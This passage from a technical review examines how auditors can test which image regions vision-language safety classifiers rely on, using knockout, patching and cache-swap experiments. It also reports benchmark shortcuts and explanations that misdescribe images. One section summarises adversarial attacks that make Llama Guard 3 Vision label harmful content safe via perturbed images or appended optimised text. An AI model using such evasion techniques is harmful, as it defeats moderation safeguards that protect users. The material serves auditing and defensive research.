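Salazar and colleagues distinguish between whether a model needs a route and whether it uses that route in a normal run. Knockout tests whether the route is needed, counterfactual patching tests whether it is used, and the noise test checks whether the other route would be enough. The +1.4 points in natural recognition correctly show that Qwen3-VL-4B does not need the direct route for these photographs, but they are misleading as evidence of whether the model uses it.

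Sometimes it only matters whether the model needs a route. For example, an engineer might hope to fix a guard model's false alarms by stopping the answer position from attending to the background. If the false alarms remain after that knockout, the fix won't work, whichever route the model normally uses.

Self-repair also gives one reason to trust large effects. Compensation usually hides part of a component's contribution, so a drop that remains is more likely to understate the contribution than to exaggerate it. McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both argue that removal experiments keep some value for this reason. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in the measured effects will seldom hide them.

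The drop should also be specific to a region. LLaVA's 75.5-point loss came from hiding the whole image from the question, which may have disrupted the model in ways unrelated to the shape. Suppose that hiding the worshippers' tokens from all later text lowers the verdict margin by 3, while hiding equally large control regions lowers it by 0.2 on average. The text still receives most of the image in both cases, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the difference. The model evidently needed something in the worshippers' tokens that neither the other tokens nor its later layers could replace.

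### Limits of patching

Patching has weaknesses too. One is that the all-layer test makes the image and text conflict, so the answer shows only which one overrides the other. The overridden input may still contribute in a normal run, where both support the same answer.

The restoration score can miss such a contribution because it uses probabilities. Suppose a model prefers "cup" to "banana" by 8 logits on the first photograph, and "banana" to "cup" by 8 on the second. Patching the question's words lowers the first preference from 8 to 4. Half of it has gone, but if these are the only two likely answers, the probability of "banana" rises from 0.03% to just 1.8%, and the restoration score is 0.02. For a guard model, it makes more sense to compute the score from the verdict margin:

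$$R_m=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_x}{m_{\tilde x}-m_x}$$

In the example, this gives $(4-8)/(-8-8)=0.25$, so the text moved the model a quarter of the way to the other answer.

The choice of the second picture matters just as much, because patching detects only information that differs between the two. Pairing the mosque meme with the same caption over a photograph of bins changes the people, the building and the setting all at once. Replacing the worshippers with another group of people outside the same mosque would test more narrowly whether the model uses the group's identity. Mirroring worked well for "left" and "right" but would be useless here, since it should not change the verdict and would turn the caption backwards. Both pictures also need to produce the same number of image tokens, so that each vector has a counterpart.

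Testing only pairs that the model answers correctly selects for easier cases. Moderation auditors might be most interested in borderline verdicts and mistakes, where the model could use a different route.

Salazar and colleagues patch all image tokens together, so the 96.7% doesn't show which part of the photograph the answer came from. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) identifies individual regions, using images that conflict with what a model has learned. It sets the image tokens of the patches that certain attention heads attend to most to zero, which changes how often LLaVA-NeXT gives the answer it had learned. But zeroing a token hides its content from every later position, so this test doesn't show which route the information from a region takes.

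None of these studies tested both, which would require path patching, a method Wang and colleagues introduced to replace a component's output only along chosen paths. For the meme, the answer position would receive counterfactual vectors for the worshippers' tokens, while every other position received the original ones. A change in the margin would show that the guard model uses the direct route for that region, even if blocking the route leaves the verdict at "unsafe".

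## Classifiers that write reasons before the verdict

Most of the experiments so far measured short answers, often a single word. Some guard models, such as the one in *GuardReasoner-Omni* and Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety in its reasoning mode, write their reasons before the label. Every position that produces a word of the reply is then an answer position that can attend to the image. The position that produces the label can also attend to the reasons. Once the model has written "the caption compares Muslim worshippers to rubbish", it may be able to produce the label without attending to the image tokens that show the worshippers. The result of a knockout therefore depends on both when the block starts and which positions it covers.

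### Short answers and step-by-step answers

Osaka and colleagues studied this timing in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. One task used computer-generated scenes of six or seven coloured shapes and asked how many had a given colour. Another used TallyQA, a public collection of counting questions about photographs. The model either gave only the answer or first reasoned step by step in at most 120 words.

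The researchers define the knockout loss as the accuracy without the knockout minus the accuracy with it:

$$\Delta_{\text{KO}}=A_{\text{base}}-A_{\text{KO}}$$

Question-side and answer-side blocking have separate controls. Question-side blocking stops the words of the question from attending to the image. Answer-side blocking stops the positions that produce the reply from attending to the image, and adds a token cutoff $\tau$ to the layer cutoff $\ell$ described earlier. In layer $k$, after the model has written $t$ tokens, the answer-side block applies if $k\ge\ell$ or $t\ge\tau$. The layer cutoff therefore acts from the first word of the reply, so only the token cutoff can test later parts of the reply separately.

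| Reply | Positions that can't attend to the image | Loss when counting shapes | Loss when counting in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Question | Yes, if the block starts below about layer 44 | Yes, if it starts below about layer 24 |
| Answer only | Formatting tokens that open the reply, or the answer itself | None observed | None observed |
| Step by step | All answer positions | Yes; two thirds as large if the block starts after 32 tokens instead of one, and small after 64 | Yes, but gone if the block starts after 32 tokens |

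When the model gave only an answer, it needed the image while processing the question but not afterwards. Answer-side blocking did reduce its accuracy when it reasoned step by step, even though the question tokens could still attend fully to the image. If guard models behave the same way, an auditor could get opposite results from the same knockout on the same meme after switching Nemotron 3.5 from direct to reasoning mode.

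The instruction to reason does not explain the difference, because the researchers observed no loss on either task when they kept that instruction but forced the reply to open with "Answer:". The two kinds of reply still differ in length, content and amount of computation, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself creates the dependence. In TallyQA, step-by-step replies were no more accurate than short ones, and under the knockout they were less accurate.

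Some step-by-step answers hardly need the image once the model has processed the question. The researchers also used GQA questions that identify an object by its relation to another and ask for its colour, such as the colour of the rope a skier is holding. Blocking attention from the answer to the image caused little loss on these questions unless attention from the question to the image was also blocked. A single colour may be easier to retain in the question's words than the colours of six shapes. A verdict that depends on one symbol could similarly need little further access to the image, while one that depends on how several people and a caption relate might need repeated access.

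The effect of blocking also depends on which layers are blocked. In an earlier version of the paper, Osaka and colleagues looked for the first layer from which answer-side blocking lowered the scores of step-by-step replies by no more than about five points when counting colours. It was layer 34 of 36 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 21 of 28 in the 7-billion version and 52 of 64 in the 32-billion one. A null result from blocking only the last quarter of the layers would therefore mean little. In the same version, they also tested the effect of renormalisation by sending the freed attention weight to an empty dummy slot instead of the remaining tokens, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

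In a small trial, the researchers also masked the cross-attention of the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision, the base of Llama Guard 3 Vision. This model, too, no longer needed the image from some layer onward.

### Before and after the text contains the needed facts

A follow-up task let the researchers tie the block to what the model had written. Suppose the lower right quarter of a scene contains a red triangle, a blue square and a red square. The researchers first ask which quarter contains the only red triangle, and they supply the correct reply, "lower right". They then ask how many blue objects are in that quarter. The first reply is true but doesn't include the colours needed to answer the second question.

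When the researchers put those colours into the first reply, answer-side blocking caused almost no loss. A reply of the same length, 95 tokens, that listed the shapes without their colours did not prevent the loss. Separate descriptions of the scene gave a similar result. A full list of the objects' attributes removed the loss, but neither a list without colours nor unrelated text did. Extra text therefore helps only if it contains the facts needed. A moderation policy doesn't describe the picture, so its length alone should not make a guard model's reasoning independent of the image.

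In the next test, the model had to write the colours itself. The researchers blocked the image either just before the model wrote the first needed colour or just after the text contained enough information to work out the count.

| Could the second question read the image? | Loss when blocking before the first needed colour | Loss when blocking after the text was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16.7 points (96 replies) | 0.0 points (85 replies) |
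| No | 29.0 points (93 replies) | 1.4 points (72 replies) |

The model may also be committed to an answer already by the time the later block applies, and some replies never reached that stage. The researchers checked the second problem using the 66 images whose replies reached both stages under both conditions, and the difference remained. They don't claim that writing the colours causes the independence.

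After 64 tokens, some replies already contained enough to determine the count, and others contained nothing useful. Among the replies that contained enough and whose question tokens had attended to the image, 42 were correct with or without the block. Among the replies with nothing useful, the block reduced correct answers from 27 to 23 if the question tokens had attended to the image, and from 62 to 29 if they hadn't. The block's effect seems to depend on both what the reply already contains and whether the question tokens had attended to the image.

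The effect of that earlier access persists even when the written text is identical. The researchers forced the model to produce the same first 64 tokens in two runs, one in which the question tokens could attend to the image and one in which they couldn't. In both runs, they then blocked attention to the image from answer token 65 onward. Accuracy fell more in the run where the question tokens couldn't attend to the image. The same words can evidently leave a model more or less dependent on the image, because their internal vectors may contain image content that the words don't express. An auditor therefore can't tell from the reasons alone whether the model still needs the image.

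When attention from the question to the image was also blocked, the blocked replies often failed in the same way. In the independent test set, 43 of the 67 wrong replies after a block at token 64 stated that only the object from the first question was present. In another set, every reply blocked within the first 32 tokens gave a count of zero. A guard model with a similar default might report nothing harmful, which would look like evidence that the blocked region had caused the "unsafe" verdict.

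### Swapping the stored image

Osaka and colleagues tested whether the reply still depends on the picture while the model is writing by replacing the picture partway through. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for every new word. They paused generation at a chosen point and replaced the image tokens' stored keys and values, in every layer, with those from another image. The question and the reply so far kept the vectors computed with the original picture.

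In the second image, the red square from the scene above might be blue, which changes the correct count from one to two. If the model then answers "two", it must have taken the colour from the new image tokens after the swap. This is a form of counterfactual patching, so it tests whether the model uses the image tokens rather than whether it needs them.

Swapping the image before the model had written a colour it needed moved its answers towards the new image's count. This effect was absent on the same 79 images when the swap came after the text was sufficient to answer. The text therefore seems to replace the image as the source of the answer, at least for these counts.

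Two controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation. Replacing an image's keys and values with newly computed ones from the same image left the reply unchanged in all 59 cases checked. The other control recoloured an object in an irrelevant quarter of the image before the model had named a needed colour. This lowered accuracy by 1.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 4.6) when the question's tokens had attended to the image, and accuracy did not change when they hadn't. Still, the swap gives the model a mixture of states that no real input would produce.

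An auditor could apply the swap to a single region. For the meme, the second picture might show a different group of people in the same place. The auditor would swap only the keys and values of the image tokens covering the group, just before the model's reasons first mention it. If the model then described the new group and the margin changed, the model was drawing on that region as it wrote its reply. Nobody seems to have tried this on a guard model.

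### Differences in InternVL3-14B

The researchers repeated the main comparisons on InternVL3-14B, a 48-layer model from another family. Short answers again depended on the question's access to the image and hardly at all on the answer positions' access. Step-by-step answers also depended on access to the image during the reply. A first reply that stated the needed colours again kept the loss small.

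Two results from Qwen2.5-VL-32B did not transfer well to InternVL3. Full descriptions protected InternVL3 when it counted shapes in a single question, but the kind of description made little difference in the follow-up task. Blocking the question increased InternVL3's later loss only if answer-side blocking started at the beginning of the reply, whereas in Qwen2.5-VL-32B the increase persisted at later cutoffs. The two models differ in size, training and family, so the cause is unclear, but an auditor would have to find the relevant part of the reply again for each guard model.

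### What models write when the image is hidden

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone how a blocked model fails. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, examined the model's replies. Their main task pairs a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle. The model has to name the fruit in one sentence and give the puzzle's answer in the next. Researchers can therefore block the image only while the model writes "The fruit in the image is", or only while it writes the fruit's name.

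"Lazy blocking" hides the image only from the position producing the current word. Total blocking hides it from every position after the image. The table gives the percentage of fruits each model named correctly.

| Model | No block | Lazy, at the fruit's name | Total, at the fruit's name | Total, during the opening words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
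| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

Hiding the image during the opening words did no harm, because the models could still attend to it when they generated the fruit's name. The large effect of lazy blocking agrees with Neo and colleagues' results on naming objects, where the direct route also mattered. Total blocking did more damage than lazy blocking in both 7-billion-parameter models, as expected if earlier text carries some of the content. The smallest model did better under total blocking because lazy blocking more often led it to answer that there was no fruit, or to name something from the puzzle.

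These wrong replies follow patterns that could mislead an auditor. LLaVA-OneVision 7B guessed common fruits, calling 104 of the 179 strawberry pictures bananas. Some correct answers under total blocking are probably guesses of this kind. Qwen2.5-VL 7B denied the image content for 109 of the same pictures. The smallest model used nouns from the puzzle in 50% to 60% of its replies, as in "the fruit in the image is money". A guard model's prompt contains many words such as "weapons" and "hate", so a model that can't read the picture might use one of those and still write "unsafe". Because the verdict would be unchanged, an auditor wouldn't see that the model had lost the evidence.

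Qwen2.5-VL sometimes recovered after the block ended. In one reply, it wrote that the fruit was not oranges and then described a close-up of oranges. A model that still has several sentences to write when the block ends has many chances to correct itself, so an auditor has to keep the block in place until the model has produced its label.

Blocking text instead of the picture can prevent the model from giving a usable reply. When Gupta and colleagues hid all previously written words from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the share of replies that named any fruit fell from 93.8% to 25.9%, and the model got stuck repeating phrases. Hiding the instruction at the point where the model should move on to the puzzle reduced the share of replies that answered the puzzle from 83.9% to 0.2%. To test whether a verdict depends on one of the stated reasons, it is therefore safer to hide only that phrase, and only from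 the position that produces the label.

### Reasons that misdescribe the picture

A classifier's written explanation may not be a reliable substitute for the knockout in identifying the region it flagged. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked whether such explanations even describe the image correctly. They used four collections of memes: Harm-C (about COVID-19), Harm-P (about US politics), MAMI (misogyny) and PrideMM (LGBTQ+ Pride). They mostly tested general vision-language models with various prompting or image-inspection methods. The baseline asked for reasons before a harmful or benign label.

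A language model first split each explanation into small visual facts, leaving out opinions and speculation. A verifier then decided whether the image supported each one. The visual evidence score is the share of supported facts:

$$\text{VES}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the image supports fact $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If an explanation of the mosque meme mentions worshippers, a mosque, blue clothing and a bin beside the door, and only the bin is missing from the image, its score is 0.75. Every fact counts equally, so an invented bin lowers the score as much as an invented weapon. The score also depends on the verifier's judgement.

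A second measure, the safety attribution score, assesses how the explanation interprets the meme. It falls when an explanation attributes harm to a benign meme, misses the harm in a harmful one, or gives the wrong kind or target of harm despite a correct "harmful" label. Wang and colleagues computed it only on explanations whose visual facts were all supported, to separate errors of interpretation from errors about what the image shows.

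The table shows the change in scores, in percent, from the baseline with the same Qwen2.5-VL model for several methods. Thyme and DeepEyes let the model inspect parts of the image, for example by cropping, while U-CoT+ and MIND add more reasoning in text.

| Method and model size | Memes | Accuracy | Visual evidence score | Safety attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme, 7B | Harm-C | 66.4 → 78.9 | 73.3 → 71.4 | 80.7 → 79.9 |
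| Thyme, 7B | PrideMM | 60.2 → 74.6 | 75.7 → 77.5 | 72.7 → 65.3 |
| U-CoT+, 32B | Harm-C | 60.5 → 72.6 | 69.1 → 59.1 | 87.5 → 87.3 |
| MIND, 32B | Harm-C | 60.5 → 68.6 | 69.1 → 55.6 | 87.5 → 82.9 |
| DeepEyes, 32B | MAMI | 69.3 → 82.8 | 80.6 → 74.1 | 89.4 → 79.1 |

A classifier can become more accurate while writing worse descriptions. With the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose while the visual evidence score fell in 22 of 28 combinations of method and dataset, though some of these changes were below one point. The larger model's baseline explanations also scored slightly lower on visual evidence than the smaller model's on all four datasets, even though they scored higher on safety attribution.

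Errors were more common in attributes and relations than in basic facts such as which objects were present. This is a problem for moderation because the harm may depend on who is doing what to whom. Tools for inspecting the image did not reliably help, partly because models seldom used them and often cropped too large an area. Wang and colleagues trained a model to use tools more selectively by rewarding tool use only when it made the explanation better grounded than one written without tools. They report that visual grounding improved by about 20% over strong baselines, with similar accuracy.

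### False reasons and true reasons without influence

Better grounding would make explanations more accurate but, as with LlavaGuard's rationales, wouldn't show that they explain the verdict. An explanation that correctly mentions the worshippers could get a perfect visual evidence score even if a slur in the caption had produced the "unsafe" label.

A written explanation can also misdescribe the image and still drive the verdict. Suppose a guard model mistakes an umbrella for a rifle, writes that a man is holding a rifle, and labels the picture unsafe because of that sentence. Hiding the umbrella's patches from the start might remove both the sentence and the label. The knockout would then correctly identify the region that led to the verdict, but a person would still have to notice that the model had misread it.

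An auditor can check whether a particular phrase influenced the label by changing that phrase, keeping the picture and the rest of the reply fixed, and measuring how the verdict margin changes. If replacing "rifle" with "umbrella" makes the margin fall sharply, the label depends on the model's own text. If the margin stays the same, the phrase may have had no influence, or the model may have taken the same information from the picture or from elsewhere in the reply. Osaka and colleagues similarly caution that, in their own results, finding enough information in a reply to give the answer doesn't prove that the model used that text.

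### Which positions to block, and when

As with short answers, the broadest test of a flagged region blocks attention from all later text to the region's image tokens in every layer. A second run also blocks attention from later image tokens. When the classifier writes reasons first, the block also has to cover every word of the reply and stay in place until the label.

In this test, the model must write new reasons because the original ones already mention the worshippers. If the auditor supplied those, the label could depend on their words even though no position can attend to the region. Supplying the original reasons is a useful test of a different question, so the two runs are worth keeping separate.

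| Region hidden from | Reasons | Block starts | What a large fall in the margin suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text after the picture | New | When the model processes the prompt | The verdict depends on the region through the text, the direct route or both |
| All text after the picture | Original, supplied word for word | When the model processes the prompt | The words of the reasons can't replace the region |
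| Answer positions only | New | At the first word of the reply | The model needs the region while it writes |
| Answer positions only | Original up to the first mention of the region, then new | Just before that mention | The model still needs the region at that point |
| Position that produces the label | Original, supplied word for word | At the label | The label needs the region directly, even with the reasons available |

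In the second row, the auditor has to recompute the vectors of the supplied reasons with the block in place, because vectors reused from the normal run would carry image content past it, as in the test with identical 64-token openings. In the last three rows, the prompt and any supplied reasons should keep their vectors from the normal run, because the aim is to test what the model still needs after processing them.

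New reasons also make the margins harder to compare, because two runs may reach the label through different text. If the guard model samples its replies, the auditor should generate several for each condition, including the control regions. Reading the replies also helps, because if one contains an apology like InternVL2's, a change from "unsafe" to "safe" is poor evidence that the model relied on the worshippers.

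## What safety and hateful-meme classifiers have been shown to use

No published study seems to have applied attention knockout to a guard model or a hateful-meme classifier. Existing knockout experiments used general vision-language models, mostly on questions about cups, fruit or coloured shapes. The nearest evidence comes from swapping internal states in general models while they judge safety, and from attacks on the inputs of one guard model. A complication is that two audits of safety benchmarks found many test cases that can be solved from the image alone or the text alone.

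### Patching an edited region in a safety verdict

The closest experiment to a region test of a moderation verdict uses counterfactual patching. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether an image and a prompt were safe together. The researchers built 60 pairs of images and gave each pair one prompt, such as "Can I serve these to someone with a peanut allergy?" The two images in a pair differ in a marked region, which makes one image safe with the prompt and the other unsafe. Two annotators agreed that every image and every prompt was harmless by itself.

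The researchers patched one layer at a time, in both directions between the safe and unsafe runs. They separately patched the image tokens of the marked region, the most important word of the prompt, and the answer position. They measured the effect with a restoration score based on the probability of "safe".

In all three models, swapping the region's tokens shifted the verdict substantially in the earlier layers and hardly at all in the later ones. Swapping the answer position's vector had little effect at first, but its average score then jumped from one layer to the next, rising from 0.09 to 0.51 in Qwen2.5-VL (at layer 44 of 64), from 0.07 to 0.53 in InternVL3 (layer 18 of 28) and from 0.39 to 0.90 in Gemma 3 (layer 26 of 48).

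The region's effect had nearly disappeared before the answer position's effect became strong. In the layers between, the information that distinguished the two images was probably somewhere else, perhaps spread over several words of the prompt, since swapping the one important word did little. This pattern would appear if the information passed from the region to the answer position through the prompt text. In that case, blocking only the answer position from attending to the region would probably leave these verdicts unchanged as well. But the score is based on probabilities, so it can also hide a partial shift in the margin.

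The models told the safe and unsafe versions apart in only 25, 15 and 25 of the 60 pairs, and the patching results cover only those pairs. In 46 of the 60 pairs, the editing software had also changed pixels outside the marked region. The reported controls don't include swapping an unedited region of the same size, which would have shown whether those changes affected the results.

### How the tone of a picture reaches Gemma 3's answer

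Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the direct and text-mediated routes more explicitly, although they did not measure moderation verdicts. (Their paper, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, has the same main title as the 2025 study of LLaVA-NeXT mentioned earlier but is a different work.) They studied personalized safety, which concerns advice that suits most people but could harm a particular user, such as a food recommendation to someone with a nut allergy. Across eight models, the answers' safety ratings depended more on the picture's emotional tone than on the question's, and pictures with a negative tone led to safer answers.

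To trace this effect in the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the researchers made 2,000 pairs of inputs with the same text but different pictures. They calculated a caution score at the answer position by subtracting the average logit of words typical of helpful replies from that of words typical of cautious ones. They used this score in place of the verdict margin and normalised its changes in the same way as $R_m$ above.

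Their first experiment changes only what the answer position receives through attention in one layer. It keeps the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ from the original run but takes the image tokens' value vectors $v_j$ from the run with the other picture. A second version swaps the text tokens' value vectors instead. All other positions keep their original states, so the method resembles the path patching described earlier, but applied to the whole picture rather than one region.

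Swapping the text values shifted the caution score much more than swapping the image values, and this effect was concentrated in the last layers. The words were identical in both runs, so the vectors at those words could differ only because they had picked up information from the pictures. In the other experiment, the researchers swapped the image values that all text positions received in one layer and let the change spread through the rest of the model. The effect was largest in the early-to-middle layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the picture's tone enters the text early and reaches the answer position from there.

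This is plausible, but the first experiment doesn't completely separate the routes. The paper's formula includes the answer position among the text tokens, and a position can attend to itself. If the answer position had taken information directly from the picture in an early layer, that information would be counted as text in a later layer's swap. The second experiment includes the answer position too. Swapping one layer at a time could also miss a direct route that contributes only a little in each of many layers.

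Tone is also a property of the whole scene, so a verdict that depends on a small detail might reach the answer differently.

Another test in the paper shows how an intervention can fail unnoticed. The researchers multiplied the vectors at the image positions in Gemma-3-12B's embedding layer by factors from 0 to 1, and a language model rated the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The safety awareness rating followed no clear pattern, with 2.07 at a factor of 0, 2.50 at 0.25 and 2.20 for the normal image. But the visual understanding rating fell only from 3.93 to 3.23 at a factor of 0, which should have removed the image entirely. The paper suggests that image information had already entered the token vectors by another path. If so, the lack of a clear effect on the safety ratings means very little. An auditor can check for this problem by applying the same mask to the guard's base model and asking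 it a simple question about the picture.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision and the text of the response

The best evidence for an actual guard model comes from attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision. Small changes to the image fooled it much more often when it was labelling the user's prompt than when it was labelling the assistant's response. The gap remained when the attacker could change the pixels without limit, with the model calling 82% of harmful prompts safe, compared with 27% of harmful responses.

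Chi and colleagues also ran a text attack on 100 harmful conversations without images. The attack appends a string of characters optimised to make the model answer "safe".

| What the model labels | Where the attack adds text | Harmful cases labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | User's prompt | 4% → 72% |
| Assistant's response | User's prompt | 16% → 30% |
| Assistant's response | Assistant's response | 16% → 75% |

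In both attacks, the verdict on a response was hard to change without altering the response itself. This fits the task, because Meta's policy defines all 13 categories by what a response does, and a harmful response is often recognisable without the picture. For example, the developers trained the model to flag any response that tries to identify a real person in an image, whether or not the name is correct, so the model may not need to use the face. Training probably also encouraged the model to rely less on the picture, because the developers added text-only examples with dummy images that had no bearing on the label.

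If hiding an image region doesn't change how Llama Guard 3 Vision labels a response, the model may therefore not be using that region. Prompt verdicts are a better target for a region test, but they are less accurate, with an F1 of 0.733 on Meta's own test set, compared with 0.938 for responses.

Still, neither attack tests how much the model uses the image in an ordinary conversation. Blocking the whole image in the cross-attention layers during response classification would test that more directly.

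### Labels that the image or the text predicts alone

The choice of test cases matters as much as the intervention. If the caption alone determines the label, a classifier can be right without using the picture, and a region knockout will show no effect. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audit public benchmarks in which safety is meant to depend on both the scene and the request. In a typical case, a question about how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled.

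Most of the results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Several results come from probes, which are separate classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors.

| Benchmark | What predicts the label | Result | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSBench, chat cases | Whether the image's longest side exceeds 640 pixels | 82.3% accuracy | Barrios and Barrios |
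| HoliSafe | The request without the image, best of 14 models | 0.914 AUROC | Barrios and Barrios |
| VLGuard | Simple colour statistics of the image | 0.989 AUROC | Zhang and colleagues |
| MMSafeAware | Simple colour statistics of the image | 1.000 AUROC | Zhang and colleagues |
| VSCBench | A probe on image tokens that can't attend to the request | 0.876 to 0.890 AUROC | Zhang and colleagues |

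The size rule for MSSBench tied or beat six of the seven commercial models that Barrios and Barrios tested. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 88.4%. A score of around 80% on these cases therefore can't show that the commercial models recognised the hazards, although the comparison doesn't establish that they use image size. The researchers released a corrected set of 88 pairs on which the size rule does no better than chance.

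Classifiers can rely on quite different kinds of shortcut. In MSSBench, every image keeps the same label under all of its requests, so a model that recognises the hazard is using relevant evidence even if it ignores the request. The benchmark can't show whether the model considered the request. Colour statistics and file dimensions are a more serious problem because they have nothing to do with why an image is unsafe. When Zhang and colleagues trained image probes on VSCBench and applied them to MSSBench, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. The probes had apparently learned features specific to the dataset they were trained on.

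To make the image useless as a cue, the researchers paired a benign and a harmful request with each of 198 photographs from another benchmark, MOSSBench. An image-only probe scores exactly 0.5 on these pairs because every photograph has both labels, but this made the wording decisive. When they replaced the photograph with a plain gray canvas, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B still reached 0.9645, compared with 0.9390 with the real photograph. After they removed every pair containing any of 80 hazard terms, the gray-canvas probe still scored 0.9760 on the remaining 133 pairs. On cases like these, a classifier could keep all its correct verdicts with the entire picture blocked.

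### A control that crosses scenes with requests

Zhang and colleagues then built a test in which neither the picture nor the request is enough on its own. Each group contains a picture of a safe scene and one of a hazardous scene, and pairs each picture with two requests, one to describe it and one for help with an action.

| | Request to describe | Request to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe scene** | Safe | Safe |
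| **Hazardous scene** | Safe | Unsafe |

A rule that uses only the image must give both hazardous-scene cases the same score. At best, the unsafe case ties with a safe one for the top score, so the rule can rank it first only half the time. The same is true of a rule that uses only the request. The limit on AUROC is higher because the best image-only rule still ranks the unsafe case above both safe-scene cases. Counting the tie as half gives $(1+1+\tfrac12)/3=5/6$, or about 0.83.

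The researchers made 600 such groups from MSSBench's chat cases. The table shows how often a probe ranked the unsafe case first. The probe used vectors from an intermediate layer (layer 11 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 7 of SmolVLM2-2.2B, a smaller vision-language model).

| What the probe receives | Qwen3-VL-8B | SmolVLM2-2.2B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Request only | 0.486 | 0.500 |
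| Image and request, processed in separate runs | 0.930 | 0.859 |
| Image and request, processed together | 0.958 | 0.930 |

A rule that ignores either input can't produce the result in the last row. The third row limits what can be concluded from this, because the probe did nearly as well when the inputs never interacted inside the model. In that test, the model processed the image and the request in separate runs, and the researchers joined the two resulting vectors. All the published ranking figures fit a test set of 142 groups. If that is the correct size, Qwen3-VL's advantage from processing both inputs together amounts to four groups.

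A probe can identify the unsafe case by adding separate scores for the two inputs. Suppose it gives a hazardous scene $a$ points and a request to act $b$ points, both positive. The four cases then score $0$, $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, so the unsafe case, which has both, always scores highest. Passing the crossed control therefore requires information from both inputs, but the model doesn't have to relate them to each other.

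The scene half of the signal may partly reflect image size. The control takes its scenes from the same chat cases in which the unsafe images tend to be larger. Colour statistics barely separate these scenes (0.586), but neither audit tests whether image size helps the probe. If a model represents larger pictures with more image tokens, a probe could combine "large picture" with "request to act" and rank many groups correctly without recognising any hazard.

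Earlier collections of hateful memes match a hateful meme with two others, one with the same picture and harmless words, and one with the same words over a harmless picture. *MARMOT* (2021), which introduced a classifier that predates the current guard models, gives an example where the classifier labelled all three memes correctly. In the hateful meme, the word "russian" had a high attention weight with "cow", a word from an automatic caption of the picture. With harmless words, the weight between the text and "cow" was lower. With a harmless picture, "russian" had almost no attention weight with the caption.

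The correct labels are stronger evidence than the attention weights, since a rule based on only the picture or only the words would have failed on one of the three examples. The attention weights suggest where the model might combine picture and words, but nobody altered them to see whether the label changed. *MARMOT* also suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat words such as "dishwasher" as a sign of misogyny, which would work on many memes without the picture.

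### Why decodable information may go unused

A successful probe shows that a model's vectors contain some information, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is a new classifier with its own weights. In a simplified example, the final vector at the answer position has just two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 when worshippers are present and −1 when they aren't. The second, $h_2$, reflects how abusive the caption is. If the guard model computes its margin as $m=2h_2$, a probe can detect the worshippers perfectly from $h_1$, but changing $h_1$ will never change the verdict.

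One result from the crossed control fits this concern. In the last layer Zhang and colleagues tested, the joint probe's ranking accuracy fell to 0.831 in Qwen3-VL and 0.556 in SmolVLM2, so information that was easy to read in the middle of the model had become harder to read near the output. The models were about to answer the request rather than judge its safety, so their output may not have required this information. The researchers didn't measure the answers and make no claim about how the models behave.

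An intervention can change a prediction even when the input it alters provides no useful evidence. The same researchers trained probes on VSCBench and MSSBench, where the label hardly depends on the request. Replacing the request with neutral filler or a different request flipped between 6% and 32% of the predictions, yet new probes trained without the request were usually at least as accurate. A knockout can likewise change a borderline prediction just by disturbing the model.

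Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues come closer to showing what the models use. They computed the average difference between safe and unsafe runs at the answer position, then scored other examples along this direction. At the layer where patching the answer position became effective, the scores predicted each model's own verdict on the image pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.94. Adding the direction to a new example's vector also shifted the verdict, so the models respond to what it encodes. But in the last layer, the same kind of score predicted the correct label with an AUROC of only 0.75 to 0.82, so the direction captures the model's decision, including its mistakes.

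Relevant information can also affect the margin without changing the verdict. Barrios and Barrios describe a user who asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. The user is above a rail yard in one photograph and on the track in the other. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, gives "unsafe" a probability of 8.5% for the first and 26.9% for the second. The margin rises from −2.4 to −1.0, so the model ranks the scenes correctly but labels both safe. Most of the fourteen open models in the study ranked such pairs better than they labelled them.

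### A shortcut inside the flagged region

A region knockout can also give a clear positive result for a filter that is right for the wrong reason. Suppose photographs of Muslim worshippers appear in a filter's training data almost only in hateful memes. The filter may learn to treat people at prayer as a sign of hate, whatever the caption. A second filter has learned to relate the caption to the people. An auditor tests both on the mosque meme and on the same photograph captioned "Eid Mubarak", a holiday greeting. The margins below are invented.

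| Filter | Caption | Normal margin | Margin with the worshippers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relates caption and people | "Trash collection is on Tuesday" | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Relates caption and people | "Eid Mubarak" | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| Uses people at prayer as a sign of hate | "Trash collection is on Tuesday" | 2.1 | −0.9 |
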